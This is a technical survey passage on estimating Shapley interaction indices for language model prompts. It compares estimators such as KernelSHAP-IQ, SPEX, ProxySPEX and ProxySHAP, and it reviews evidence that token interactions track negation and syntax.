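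| Index | Estimator | Film reviews | Bank marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | regression | 887 | 894 |
| Shapley-Taylor | permutation sampling | 2,781 | 7,368 |
| Shapley interaction | permutation sampling | 3,960 | 10,422 |

For the reviews, Faith-Shap needed less than 3% of the coalitions and the Shapley interaction index about 12%. But each index has its own exact values and its own estimator, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the index. An absolute error of 0.001 is also easier to reach for an index with smaller scores. Tsai and colleagues used Lasso for Faith-Shap. This lowers the noise, but with a fixed penalty it leaves some bias however many coalitions they run.

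A fairer comparison would use regression for the Shapley interaction index as well. Fumagalli and colleagues thought it unlikely that the index had a suitable regression form when they published SHAP-IQ in 2023, but several of them found one a year later.

### KernelSHAP-IQ

Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by linear regression on sampled coalitions. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) extends this method to interactions, one order at a time. It first estimates the Shapley values and subtracts their predictions from the outputs. It then fits the pair scores to what is left, subtracts again, and goes on to triples.

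The second step relies on the n-Shapley correction for pairs, which subtracts half of a pair's interaction from each word's score. If a coalition contains both words, the two halves cancel the interaction added for the pair. If it contains only one, minus half the interaction remains. A pair's interaction therefore affects the prediction only for coalitions that contain exactly one of its words.

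"Not good" is a small example of this. Its Shapley values of −2 and 0.5 predict an output of −2 for "not" alone and 0.5 for "good" alone. The actual outputs are −0.5 and 2, so both predictions are too low by 1.5, half the magnitude of the −3 interaction.

Fumagalli and colleagues prove that, for pairs, a suitably weighted regression over all coalitions gives the exact Shapley interaction index when there are at least four players. For larger groups, they have a conjecture, which they checked numerically. For these groups, regression alone is not enough, so the method adds a weighted sum over the smallest and largest coalitions, much as SHAP-IQ does. Because the method works order by order, errors in the Shapley values carry over into the pair scores and then into the triple scores.

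Another variant fits interactions of all orders in a single regression. It was often accurate with few model calls, but its interaction scores do not converge to the index, so adding more calls eventually stops improving them.

SVARM-IQ refines SHAP-IQ by averaging separately over coalitions of each size and each overlap with the group. On 14-word reviews with DistilBERT, it tied with KernelSHAP-IQ for the best results on pairs, but KernelSHAP-IQ was better on triples. Regression can therefore help estimate the Shapley interaction index too, so the gap in Tsai and colleagues' table is not a reason to prefer Faith-Shap.

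### Paired sampling and PolySHAP

Interactions also matter when estimating only Shapley values, because a linear regression on a small sample can attribute a joint effect to individual members of the group. PolySHAP therefore fits interaction terms as well, then splits each term equally among its members to get the Shapley values. With terms for all groups up to order k, the fitted coefficients are Faith-Shap scores. PolySHAP can also use any selection of groups, and its Shapley estimates still converge to the exact values.

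Many programs use a simpler method called paired sampling. Whenever they run the model on a coalition, they also run it on the complement, which contains the words the coalition leaves out. Although KernelSHAP fits no pair terms, Fumagalli, Witter and Musco prove that with paired sampling it gives exactly the same Shapley values as PolySHAP with all pair terms on the same sample, provided that the sample is large enough to determine those terms.

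This happens because if a coalition splits a pair, so does its complement. The pair's interaction shifts both outputs by the same amount, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. In the last example, "not good", v("not") − v("good") = −0.5 − 2 = −2.5, which is also the difference between the Shapley values of −2 and 0.5. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) generalises this by showing that Shapley values depend only on the differences v(S) − v(Sᶜ), where Sᶜ is the complement of S. It also proves a conjecture from *PolySHAP* that, with paired sampling, fitting terms up to any odd order gives the same Shapley values as going one order higher.

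Paired sampling keeps pair effects out of the Shapley values but doesn't return interaction scores. By symmetry, the Shapley interaction index of a pair depends only on the sums v(S) + v(Sᶜ), so the differences v(S) − v(Sᶜ) contain no information about it.

With paired sampling, PolySHAP can improve on KernelSHAP only by adding triples, and the benefit varies. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues compared mean squared errors at roughly 100 model calls per player. On Estate, a tabular dataset with 15 features, the error was 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ for LeverageSHAP (KernelSHAP with improved sampling) and 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ with triples added. On 14-word reviews with DistilBERT, adding triples did not help, with an error of 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ without them and 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ with them.

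### Selecting words or interactions first

For a long prompt of, say, 100 words, one can score each word individually, keep the 15 most influential, and compute interactions only among those. This reduces the number of pairs from 4,950 to 105. It also makes exact calculation possible if the other 85 words are either always present or always absent. Either choice defines a different game from the original, because the scores then describe the 15 words only with the other 85 fixed that way.

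The selection can also discard the words with the strongest interactions. Selecting words by the effect each has on its own discards "just" from "not just good", although "just" reverses the verdict. Selecting them by the effect of deleting each in turn discards both words of "superb, brilliant", because each makes the other redundant. Shapley values would keep all of these words, but they can be zero for a word whose interactions have opposite signs.

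Selecting interactions instead of words avoids some of these losses. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues propose OddSHAP, which fits decision trees to the sampled outputs, uses them to find the important interactions, and includes only those in its regression. On the DistilBERT reviews its error was 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, lower than either figure above. The Shapley values converge for any selection of terms, even if the trees miss an interaction. But a group left out of the regression gets no interaction score.

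### When exact scores are cheap

Some value functions do not require sampling. Tsai and colleagues point out that if no group larger than some fixed size has a nonzero Möbius coefficient, one can compute Faith-Shap exactly from coalitions up to that size. With no effects above order 3, a 15-word prompt needs 576 calls instead of 32,768.

But one has to know that the higher-order effects are absent. Tsai and colleagues give their eleven-player game as an example of order 2, although it has coefficients of every order from 2 to 11. At p = 0.1, using only effects up to pairs would give a predicted payoff of 104.5 for the whole group, but the actual payoff is 5.5. Comparing the prediction with the output on the full prompt would expose such a mistake.

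Hasegawa and Okada (2025), in *Interaction Tensor SHAP*, study value functions written as a *tensor train*, a chain with two small matrices for each word, one for when the word is present and one for when it is absent. Multiplying the appropriate matrices along the chain gives v(S). A function that only adds the words' effects needs matrices no larger than two by two. Hasegawa and Okada prove that parallel processors can compute Shapley-Taylor scores of a fixed order exactly and very quickly for value functions in this form. For general tensor networks, whose connections need not form a chain, the problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. They conclude that the difficulty comes from how the value function is represented, not from the index.

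A language model is not already in tensor-train form, and converting its 2ⁿ outputs into that form would require model calls and probably approximation. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues list other models that have exact algorithms, including decision trees, nearest-neighbour methods and some graph neural networks, but their list includes no general-purpose language model. Researchers can still fit a tree model to a language model's sampled outputs and compute the tree model's interactions exactly. These scores only approximate the language model's interactions, and any error comes from the fit.

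## Finding interactions in long prompts

Regression would need at least 79 million model calls to score every group of up to five words in a 100-word prompt. If most of those scores are close to zero, far fewer calls can be enough. Kang and colleagues assume that a small number of interactions determines most of the output, and their algorithm, SPEX, searches for them without listing the rest. They have run it on film reviews of more than 1,000 words.

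### Sparse in which representation?

Möbius coefficients build the value function out of ANDs, because a(T) counts only when every member of T is present. SPEX uses the *Fourier representation*, which builds the same function out of parities:

v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| × F(T), summed over all sets T.

In the sum for v(S), F(T) is added if S contains an even number of T's members and subtracted if it contains an odd number. F(T) is the average of v(S) over all 2ⁿ coalitions S, with the same signs. For "not good", the coefficients are 0 for the empty set, 1 for "not", −0.25 for "good" and −0.75 for the pair. The value of the full review is therefore 0 − 1 + 0.25 − 0.75 = −1.5, as before. Multiplying F(T) by (−2)^|T| gives the Banzhaf interaction index, which for the pair is 4 × (−0.75) = −3.

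A function can be sparse when written as a sum of ANDs but dense when written as a sum of parities, or the reverse. Let x be 1 if a word is present and 0 if it is absent. Then x = [1 − (−1)^x]/2, so an AND of t words is a product of t such factors, which expands into 2^t parity terms. Conversely, (−1)^x = 1 − 2x, so a parity of t words expands into 2^t ANDs.

| Function of t words | Möbius coefficients | Fourier coefficients |
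|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 2^t, each of size 1/2^t |
| Parity | 2^t, of sizes from 1 to 2^t | 1 |

An AND of ten words has one non-zero Möbius coefficient and 1,024 non-zero Fourier coefficients. For "not just good", four of the eight Möbius coefficients are non-zero, as are all eight Fourier coefficients. Fixed phrases such as "green hand" need fewer coefficients in the Möbius representation. A chain of negations, each reversing the verdict, is closer to a parity. The maximum order is the same in both representations, so if no effect involves more than five words, switching between them multiplies the number of coefficients by at most 32.

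Kang and colleagues chose the Fourier representation because it is less sensitive to noise. A five-word Möbius coefficient accumulates the errors of 32 outputs, whereas a Fourier coefficient is an average, in which errors tend to cancel. The researchers report that an earlier algorithm by some of them, which relied on Möbius sparsity, failed in practice for this reason. SPEX therefore finds the large Fourier coefficients first, then converts them into Möbius coefficients or Shapley interactions.

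### Collisions and codes

SPEX first gives each word a random eight-bit label. It then builds one coalition for each of the 256 possible eight-bit strings. A word is present in a coalition if its label and the string share a 1 at an odd number of positions. The model runs on these 256 coalitions, and a Fourier transform turns the outputs into 256 numbers, which we can think of as bins.

Each bin holds the sum of many Fourier coefficients. A group's bin number is the XOR of its words' labels, which has a 1 wherever an odd number of the labels have a 1. If "never" is labelled 011 and "fails" is labelled 101, the pair falls into bin 110, along with any single word labelled 110 and many larger groups.

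These collisions are deliberate, and they do little harm because few coefficients are large. If there are 100 large coefficients, each has about a 68% chance of being the only large one in its bin. SPEX uses three independent labellings, which raises the chance of this happening at least once to about 97%.

SPEX next identifies the group behind a bin's value. It chooses a set of words and flips them in all 256 coalitions, removing those that were present and restoring those that were absent. F(T) changes sign if T contains an odd number of the flipped words and otherwise stays the same. Comparing the bin before and after the flip therefore gives one bit of information about T. Seven flips are enough to identify a single word among 128 if the words are numbered in binary and each flip covers the words with a 1 in a different position.

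Identifying a group of several words takes more flips, and SPEX uses an error-correcting code to do it. In such a code, a sender adds check bits to a message, each recording the parity of some of the message's bits, and the receiver uses them to locate bits that changed in transmission. SPEX treats the prompt as a message of zeros in which the members of T are the errors, and the sign changes supply the check bits. Its BCH code can locate up to five errors with about 5 × log₂ n check bits. A sign made wrong by small coefficients in the same bin also counts as an error, so SPEX is certain to decode a group of three words only if at most two signs are wrong.

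After SPEX decodes a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from the corresponding bin in each labelling. This can leave another large coefficient alone in its bin, so the algorithm repeats the decoding until it can decode nothing more.

For 100 words, the code needs 40 flips. With the unflipped coalitions, this makes 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 model calls, which take 52 minutes at ten calls a second. For 1,000 words, the number rises by 37%, to 43,008. A later paper by the same group gives a figure of about 20,000 calls for 100 inputs. Using 64 bins instead of 256 cuts the calls by three quarters but leaves more collisions. All the coalitions are known in advance, so the calls can run in parallel.

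### How well SPEX predicts masked outputs

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. DistilBERT classified film reviews. A Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters answered questions from DROP, which require counting or arithmetic on a passage, and from HotpotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The players were sentences in HotpotQA and words in the other two tasks. For the questions, the value function measured how probable the model found its original answer. The scores below are R², the share of variation explained, on 10,000 random coalitions per text:

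| Task and length | SPEX | Best single-player method | Best interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | too costly |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | too costly |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | too costly |

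Faith-Banzhaf was the best interaction index in every case. It beat SPEX on HotpotQA questions with 16 to 63 sentences, so SPEX's main advantage is that it still works when listing every group is infeasible. On the longest texts, SPEX improved on the single-player methods by 0.07 to 0.12, and on DROP it left almost half of the variation unexplained.

These results are weaker evidence for sparsity than the coefficient counts alone would be. SPEX found an average of 370 coefficients in the shortest reviews and 82 in the longest, but its R² also fell, from 1.00 to 0.71. The unexplained 29% of the variance in the longest reviews may come from many small coefficients that SPEX cannot decode. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail if the interactions are not sparse.

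HotpotQA also allows a comparison with human judgement, because annotators marked the sentences needed to answer each question. Kang and colleagues took the ten strongest interactions for each question and calculated the share of sentences in them that annotators had marked. SPEX scored higher than third-order Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf at every number of model calls. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found consisted of exactly the three marked sentences.

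Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, point out that the annotators in this comparison marked relevant text, not interactions. A group of three marked sentences gets full credit even if each sentence helps the model separately, so the test shows that SPEX finds relevant sentences but not that it is right about how they combine. The criticism is more notable because Yu also co-wrote the SPEX paper. On a five-tier scale of evidence, Sanchez and Yu rate SPEX as partly meeting three tiers and not addressing the other two. They note that its developers tested it on only a handful of datasets and did not use its findings to improve a model's reasoning.

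### Boosted trees instead of codes

Tens of thousands of calls are expensive for a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce the number by adding the *hierarchy assumption*: if a group has a large Fourier coefficient, most of its subsets do too. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Run the model on random coalitions, each of which contains any given word with probability 1/2.
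2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. These are decision trees added one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.
3. Extract the Fourier coefficients of the trees and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in their tests.
4. Refit the remaining coefficients to the outputs by regression, if this lowers the error in cross-validation.

The third step needs no further model calls, because a tree's coefficients can be computed from those of its branches. When a tree splits on a word, each group of other words has one coefficient in the branch where the word is absent and another in the branch where it is present. Half the sum of the two is the group's coefficient in the whole tree, and half their difference (absent minus present) is the coefficient of the group with the word added. For example, in a tree for "not good" that splits on "good" first, the coefficient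 of "not" is 0.25 in the branch without "good" and 1.75 in the branch with it. Half the sum is 1, the coefficient of "not" in the whole tree, and half the difference is −0.75, the coefficient of the pair.

Trees suit hierarchical functions because they grow one split at a time. If an output is 1 when both "green" and "hand" are present and 0 otherwise, splitting on "green" helps because the output is always 0 without the word and averages 1/2 with it. The tree can then split on "hand". With a parity function, the first split doesn't help. If the output is 1 when both words or neither are present and −1 otherwise, it averages 0 with or without "green".

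Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness on a synthetic function made of ten random parities of five words each, with no effects from smaller groups. The boosted trees predicted the function poorly, even though it has only ten coefficients. SPEX does not need smaller groups to find larger ones, so it should handle such a function better.

To check whether real models are hierarchical, Butler and colleagues ran SPEX until its R² exceeded 0.9 on 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images. For each group with one of the largest coefficients, they removed one member at a time and counted how often the smaller group's coefficient was also among the largest. On average, it was more than 80% of the time in both tasks. Nearly all the groups with large coefficients could also be built up one member at a time through other such groups.

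This is good evidence that trees will work on such tasks, but it doesn't show that words in large interactions also matter separately. A pure AND is fully hierarchical too. If "green" and "hand" have an effect only together, the empty set, each word and the pair all have Fourier coefficients of the same size, even though only the pair has a nonzero Möbius coefficient. The two models tested were small encoders, DistilBERT and the image-text model CLIP, not generative language models.

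On those two tasks, ProxySPEX matched SPEX's faithfulness with about a tenth of the model calls. The speedup was smaller, about threefold on DistilBERT and fivefold on CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time. It should approach tenfold as each call takes longer. Butler and colleagues also tested ProxySPEX on longer DROP and HotpotQA texts, where it predicted the outputs better than Lasso restricted to single players. (For HotpotQA, the main text lists an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and the appendix a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model.) The method also works on other kinds of player, including attention heads.

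The generative models in these long-text experiments date from 2024 and have at most 8 billion parameters. The SPEX and ProxySPEX papers give no evidence that the much larger models now in use have equally sparse or hierarchical interactions. Anyone with access to those models' output probabilities could check this fairly easily by measuring R² on fresh coalitions, which shows whether the explanation has missed much of the variation.

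### Exact extraction and a correction

ProxySHAP, which Thies and colleagues published in May 2026, also fits boosted trees, but it calculates the trees' interactions exactly, leaf by leaf, without using Fourier coefficients. A tree of depth d can have up to about 4^d Fourier coefficients, or 65,536 for a depth of eight, so ProxySPEX has to discard most of them before refitting.

A coalition reaches a leaf if it contains every word in a set R and no word in another set L. The leaf for "good" without "not" has a value of 2 and contributes 2 × [AND("good") − AND("not", "good")], which adds −2 to the pair's interaction. The leaf for "not" alone adds 0.5 and the leaf for both words adds −1.5, for a total of −3.

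If L has ten words, this expansion contains 1,024 ANDs. But an index gives a group a share of each AND that depends only on the number of words in it, so ProxySHAP can add them up by size instead of one at a time. The contribution of a leaf with value c to the interaction of a group S is

c × Σ (−1)^(i + u) × C(ℓ − u, i) × q(s, i + u + r), summed over i from 0 to ℓ − u,

where ℓ and r are the sizes of L and R, u is the number of members of S in L, and q is the index's share. The time for one interaction grows in proportion to the number of nodes in the trees. In most of Thies and colleagues' tests this was between twice and more than 10,000 times as fast as going through Fourier coefficients. A group scores zero unless all its words appear on the same path from the root to a leaf, so the trees also determine which interactions are worth calculating.

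ProxySHAP can correct for errors in the fit by estimating the interactions of the *residual*, the difference between the model's output and the trees' prediction, and adding them to the scores. It estimates them by sample reuse on the coalitions it has already run. If the outputs are around 2 and the trees' errors around 0.2, this estimate has about a tenth of the noise that sample reuse would produce on the outputs themselves. With the correction, the scores become exact once the sample covers all coalitions.

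For long prompts, the correction often makes the scores worse overall because reusing samples adds noise. On 32 tabular datasets, it improved the scores of pairs in games with up to 90 players, given enough model calls. For triples, it made the scores worse above 30 players even with the largest samples. For Banzhaf interactions between pairs, it stopped helping at about 35 players with 35,000 coalitions. Thies and colleagues therefore advise using it mainly below 30 players.

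Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP usually had the lowest error, with either few or many model calls. KernelSHAP-IQ sometimes did better on pairs in games of about 30 players with many calls. Thies and colleagues gave ProxySPEX the same default trees as ProxySHAP, although Butler and colleagues tune theirs. The comparison between ProxySHAP and ProxySPEX is therefore mainly between ways of extracting interactions from the same trees.

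The benchmark contains little evidence about long prompts. Its only text dataset consists of 14-word film reviews classified by DistilBERT. The three games with more than 1,000 players are tabular and use boosted-tree models, which a tree-based method can imitate easily. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias and report that ProxySHAP also did well on other kinds of model. The experiment closest to a long prompt uses CLIP on images and captions, with about 60 to 72 players. ProxySHAP gave better explanations than ProxySPEX there, and the correction added computing time without improving the explanations.

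### Searching for Möbius coefficients directly

If a model mostly responds to ANDs, searching in the Möbius representation should take fewer model calls than searching in the Fourier representation. *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (Erginbas, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives two algorithms that choose each coalition based on earlier results.

Both algorithms split the coefficients into smaller and smaller sets. The full review "not just good" scores 2.5, the sum of all its coefficients. Without "just" it scores −1.5, so the coefficients of groups that contain "just" must add up to 4. To split these further, the algorithms compare "just good" with "good". Both phrases score 2, so groups with "just" but without "not" add up to 0, and the algorithms discard them. "Not just" and "not" both score −0.5, which rules out groups with "just" but without "good". The 4 must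 therefore be the coefficient of the three words together.

Suppose s coefficients are non-zero and none involves more than d of the n words. The fully adaptive algorithm finds them all with a number of calls proportional to s × d × log(n/d). Erginbas and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a factor of about log s. For 100 coefficients of up to five words each in a 1,000-word prompt, the expression is about 3,800 using base-2 logarithms, though the actual number of calls also depends on a constant factor.

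The fully adaptive algorithm is hard to run in parallel because each call depends on the results of earlier ones. The partially adaptive version needs about d times as many calls, roughly 19,000 in the same example, but it groups them into about 190 rounds (again up to a constant), and the calls within a round can run in parallel.

The guarantees require that no set of non-zero coefficients, or at least none the algorithm examines, adds up to zero. Redundant words violate this condition. In "superb, brilliant", each word has a coefficient of 2 and the pair has −2. Deleting "superb" leaves the score at 2, so the algorithm finds no interaction involving "superb" and discards both its solo effect and the pair's. Erginbas and colleagues argue that such cancellations almost never happen if the coefficients are random, but redundancy is common in ordinary writing and produces them systematically.

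Real outputs also contain small effects and rounding errors, so few sums would be exactly zero. The algorithms would have to discard sets whose sums fall below some threshold in magnitude, which makes them more likely to lose large coefficients that nearly cancel. Erginbas and colleagues tested the algorithms in simulations, on networks derived from logic circuits and metabolism, but not on language models. The potential saving depends on solving the noise problem that led Kang and colleagues to prefer the Fourier representation.

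### Random masks and the full prompt

The R² scores for SPEX and ProxySPEX are measured on coalitions that include each word with probability 1/2. In a 100-word prompt, about 96% of these coalitions contain between 40 and 60 words, and a sample of 10,000 will almost never include one with more than 75. A high R² therefore shows that the explanation predicts the model's response when about half the words are missing, whereas the user wants to know about the response to the full text.

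The difference matters most for effects that need many words at once. Suppose ten words together raise the log-odds by 2, but any nine of them have no effect. A random coalition contains all ten with probability 1/1,024, so the effect adds 2² × (1/1,024) × (1,023/1,024), or about 0.004, to the variance of the output. A single word that raises the log-odds by 0.2 adds 0.2² × 1/4 = 0.01. Omitting the ten-word effect from an explanation therefore lowers R² less than omitting the single word, even though the ten-word effect is ten times as large in the full prompt.

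This also weakens the argument that a high R² proves that language models use only small groups of words. R² computed on random masks gives large ANDs very little weight, so missing them would hardly lower it.

Kang and colleagues also replace each missing word or sentence with an unknown-word token, even for Llama, so half of a typical test prompt is filler. If the model can't interpret text with that much filler, its outputs may depend on a few remaining keywords, which would make its interactions look sparser than they are in normal use.

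A removal test stays closer to the full prompt. Researchers use the explanation to pick the few words whose removal should change the output most, then remove them and measure the change. On DROP and HotpotQA texts with 32 to 63 players, removing the words picked by SPEX changed the output more than removing those picked by any other method tested. On longer texts, SPEX's picks had more effect than those of single-player methods. Butler and colleagues found that ProxySPEX's picks changed the output over 20% more than those of single-player methods. These results are encouraging because the test starts from the prompt the user wrote, but it checks only which words matter, not the size or sign of the interactions.

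Reporting the error separately for each number of missing words would help. Improving the explanation for nearly complete prompts is harder with SPEX, because its codes require each word to be present in half of the coalitions, than with trees, which can be fitted to any sample. ProxySHAP normally draws every coalition size equally often, so its trees are fitted to many nearly complete prompts. ProxySPEX could do the same if its first step were changed.

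## What token interactions have shown about language

To learn how a model handles language, researchers compare token interactions with structures that linguists have described, such as negation, grammar and idiom. They do this because an explanation can predict a model's outputs on masked prompts without showing much about how the model handles language. The first comparisons used a handful of sentences from film reviews.

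### Negation, intensification and the problem of chosen examples

Dhamdhere and colleagues applied the Shapley-Taylor index to a sentiment classifier on a hundred test reviews. The classifier was a convolutional network, an older design than today's language models, and they removed words by setting their embeddings to zero. In "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the interaction that captures the negation made up 0.778 of the total change in the output. They interpreted an interaction of 0.1 between "both" and "inspiring" as intensification.

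Tsai and colleagues found a similar negation in BERT with Faith-Shap, this time deleting the absent words. In a positive review, "never" and "forgot" each had a negative score, but their interaction was 0.818. In a negative review, "only" and "good" each had a positive score, but their interaction was −0.375.

These examples are plausible, but they are weak evidence because the researchers picked them for being interesting. A hundred 15-word reviews contain 10,500 pairs of words, so some large scores would fall on meaningful pairs even if the index had nothing to do with meaning. Scores are also easy to explain after the fact. Dhamdhere and colleagues found an interaction of 0.48 between "A" and "crisp" at the start of a review, and suggested that "crisp" is stronger in that position. For a score of −0.545 in a sentence about a director's "terrific effort", they suggested that praise counts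 for less in the third person. They proposed both explanations after seeing the scores and did not test either on other reviews.

We also cannot tell from a few successful examples how often the network fails. Using negation to test a network, as Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed, would require collecting every negated phrase in a set of reviews and counting how many had the expected interaction.

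In *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) built a tree of interactions for the whole sentence instead of using hand-picked pairs. Their method repeatedly merges neighbouring words or phrases that interact strongly. It scores each phrase by its *interaction benefit*. This is the Shapley value of the phrase as a single player, minus the sum of the Shapley values each of its words would have if the phrase's other words were always absent. For two words, this is the Shapley interaction index.

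In "not just good", both "not just" and "just good" have a benefit of 2. The whole phrase has a benefit of 2.5 − (−0.5 + 0 + 2) = 1, so whichever pair merges first, the second merge adds −1. "Not" and "good" have a Möbius coefficient of −3, but they cannot merge first because they are not neighbours. Zhang and colleagues' measure of the interaction a merge leaves out also considers only neighbouring phrases.

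The tree-building method was applied to five kinds of network, including BERT, and deliberately uses no grammar written by linguists. But it produces a tree for any sentence, even if the interaction scores are noise, so we need some independent knowledge of what the network has learned to judge whether the tree is right.

### Networks that must have learned a grammar

Jumelet and Zuidema obtained that knowledge by training small networks on artificial languages. They trained each network to tell well-formed strings from strings with one small error, stopping only when it made no mistakes on the training or test set. They argue that such a network must rely on the rules of the language, since no shortcut solves the task completely. An interaction method should then give its highest scores to the symbols that the rules connect. They report results for LSTMs, an older type of network that reads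 one symbol at a time, and say that transformers gave similar results.

Their metric is the *average relative rank*. For each symbol with a known partner, they rank all the symbols in the string by how strongly they interact with it, from 0 for the weakest to N − 1 for the strongest in a string of N symbols. The metric is

ARR = average of [rank of the partner / (N − 1)] over all the known pairs.

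A score of 1 means that the partner always comes first, and random scores give about 0.5.

The comparison included the Shapley interaction and Shapley-Taylor indices, along with Integrated Hessians and two simpler methods, all three of which use second derivatives of the network. It also included Group Ablation, which measures how much the output changes when both symbols are removed, and Archipelago, which measures how much it changes when only those symbols are kept. Neither of these last two methods isolates an interaction as a discrete derivative does. For example, two symbols that each add 1 to the output independently would have a Group Ablation score of 2, even though they don't interact.

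The simpler language only requires the first two symbols of a string to be the same. With zero embeddings as the baseline, the Shapley interaction index scored 0.70 and Shapley-Taylor 0.83. With symbols sampled from other strings, both scored 1.00, whether those strings were well-formed or corrupted. A string that begins with "aa" shows why. Replacing one "a" with "b" breaks the rule, but replacing both does not, so the discrete derivative is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. The later symbols never affect the output, so every pair that includes one scores zero.

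Archipelago scored 1.00 with corrupted strings and 0.24 with well-formed ones. It inserts a pair into another string, and a matching pair can repair that string only if it is corrupted.

The second language contains strings of up to 20 correctly nested round and square brackets. One very effective baseline for it replaces each bracket with one of the other type facing the same way. In "()[]", changing both round brackets to square ones leaves the string well-formed, but changing only one breaks it. If well-formed strings score 1 and others 0, each matching pair in this string has a Shapley interaction of 4/3 and every other pair has 1/3.

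The average relative ranks for the bracket language were:

| Baseline | Group Ablation | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor | Integrated Hessians | Archipelago |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero embedding | 0.684 | 0.555 | 0.583 | 0.591 | 0.466 |
| Other bracket type | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.837 | 0.528 |
| Well-formed strings | 0.916 | 0.921 | 0.876 | 0.723 | 0.250 |
| Corrupted strings | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.820 | 0.665 | 0.554 |
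| Symbols by frequency | 0.822 | 0.876 | 0.881 | – | – |
| Symbols by frequency at each position | 0.821 | 0.885 | 0.906 | – | – |
| Missing symbols sampled together | 0.938 | 0.923 | 0.952 | – | – |
| Conditional on remaining symbols | 0.956 | 0.989 | 0.991 | – | – |

The two simpler derivative methods use no baseline and scored 0.413 and 0.542.

The choice of baseline affected the results far more than the choice of Shapley index. With the same baseline, the indices never differed by more than 0.075, while the Shapley interaction index ranged from 0.555 to 1.000 across baselines. With zero embeddings as the baseline, that index did little better than chance on a network that had mastered the grammar. A mismatch between interactions and a known structure therefore does not show that the model failed to learn the structure.

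### From brackets to English sentences

Jumelet and Zuidema then studied RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, after training on the CoLA dataset to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. They used sentences of at most 14 tokens, so that they could calculate the Shapley indices exactly. They took the expected structure from an automatic parser, which links each word to a *parent*, the word it depends on grammatically. In "red car", for example, "car" is the parent of "red". The metric was now the relative rank of each word's parent:

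| Baseline | Group Ablation | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor | Integrated Hessians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero embedding | 0.702 | 0.746 | 0.741 | 0.577 |
| Padding token | 0.757 | 0.668 | 0.708 | 0.516 |
| Words by frequency | 0.518 | 0.714 | 0.704 | – |
| Missing words sampled together | 0.491 | 0.696 | 0.658 | – |

A score of 0.75 in a 14-token sentence means that about three words typically interact more strongly with a word than its parent does. The Shapley indices scored above 0.65 with every baseline, which is some evidence that they are related to grammar. However, they scored highest with the zero embedding, which had been the worst baseline on brackets. Jumelet and Zuidema infer that zero is a more neutral value in RoBERTa than in the small networks.

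Jumelet and Zuidema offer two explanations for the difference. Success on an artificial grammar may not carry over to natural language, or the methods may work equally well on RoBERTa and RoBERTa may use grammatical links less than they expected. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because nobody knows which interactions RoBERTa uses. The small networks had to learn the bracket rules, but RoBERTa need not represent a sentence as the parser does. Jumelet and Zuidema use the term "Attribution Generalisation problem" for the general difficulty of carrying results from small, controlled settings to large models.

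The two experiments also differed in their baselines. The two best baselines for the Shapley indices on brackets were swapping bracket types and conditional sampling, but English has no obvious counterpart to the first, and the researchers left conditional sampling on RoBERTa for future work. Random replacement also affects the two languages differently. In a language with four symbols, a random bracket has a fair chance of fitting, but in one with thousands of words, two random words will make most sentences unacceptable whichever words they replace. This probably explains why Group Ablation fell to chance level with sampled words.

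The comparison with 0.5 also makes the methods look somewhat better than they are. A word's parent is often next to it, so a method that ranked nearby words highest would beat a random ranking. Group Ablation, which scored highest, could also benefit from the importance of single words, because a main verb is the parent of several words and removing it damages almost any sentence. Jumelet and Zuidema did not compare their results with a ranking by distance or by single-word effects. They found that the match with the parser was worse in longer sentences (a rank correlation of −0.38 for Group Ablation with padding) and only weakly related to the model's acceptability judgement (0.14).

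### A syntax result that reversed

A later project controlled for distance and compared GPT-2, which predicts the next token, with BERT, which fills in masked ones. For pairs of tokens in Wikipedia text, the researchers measured how strongly the two interacted in the prediction of a third token and counted the steps between them in the parser's tree. They then correlated interaction strength with the number of steps, separately for each combination of distances between the two tokens and from them to the predicted word. A negative correlation means that grammatically closer tokens interact more strongly.

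Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* that BERT relies more on syntax than GPT-2 does. An earlier workshop abstract, *Shapley Interactions for Complex Feature Attribution*, had reached the same conclusion. But the version published at the ACL conference, *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (Singhvi, Misra and colleagues, 2025), found the opposite, that interactions follow syntax in GPT-2 and not in BERT.

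| | 2024 version | Published version, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Significant correlations, GPT-2 | all negative | all negative |
| Significant correlations, BERT | all negative, and stronger than in GPT-2 | five negative, five positive |
| Maximum sentence length | 50 tokens | 20 tokens |
| Replacement for an absent token | padding token | not stated |
| Sampling | none described | permutation sampling |

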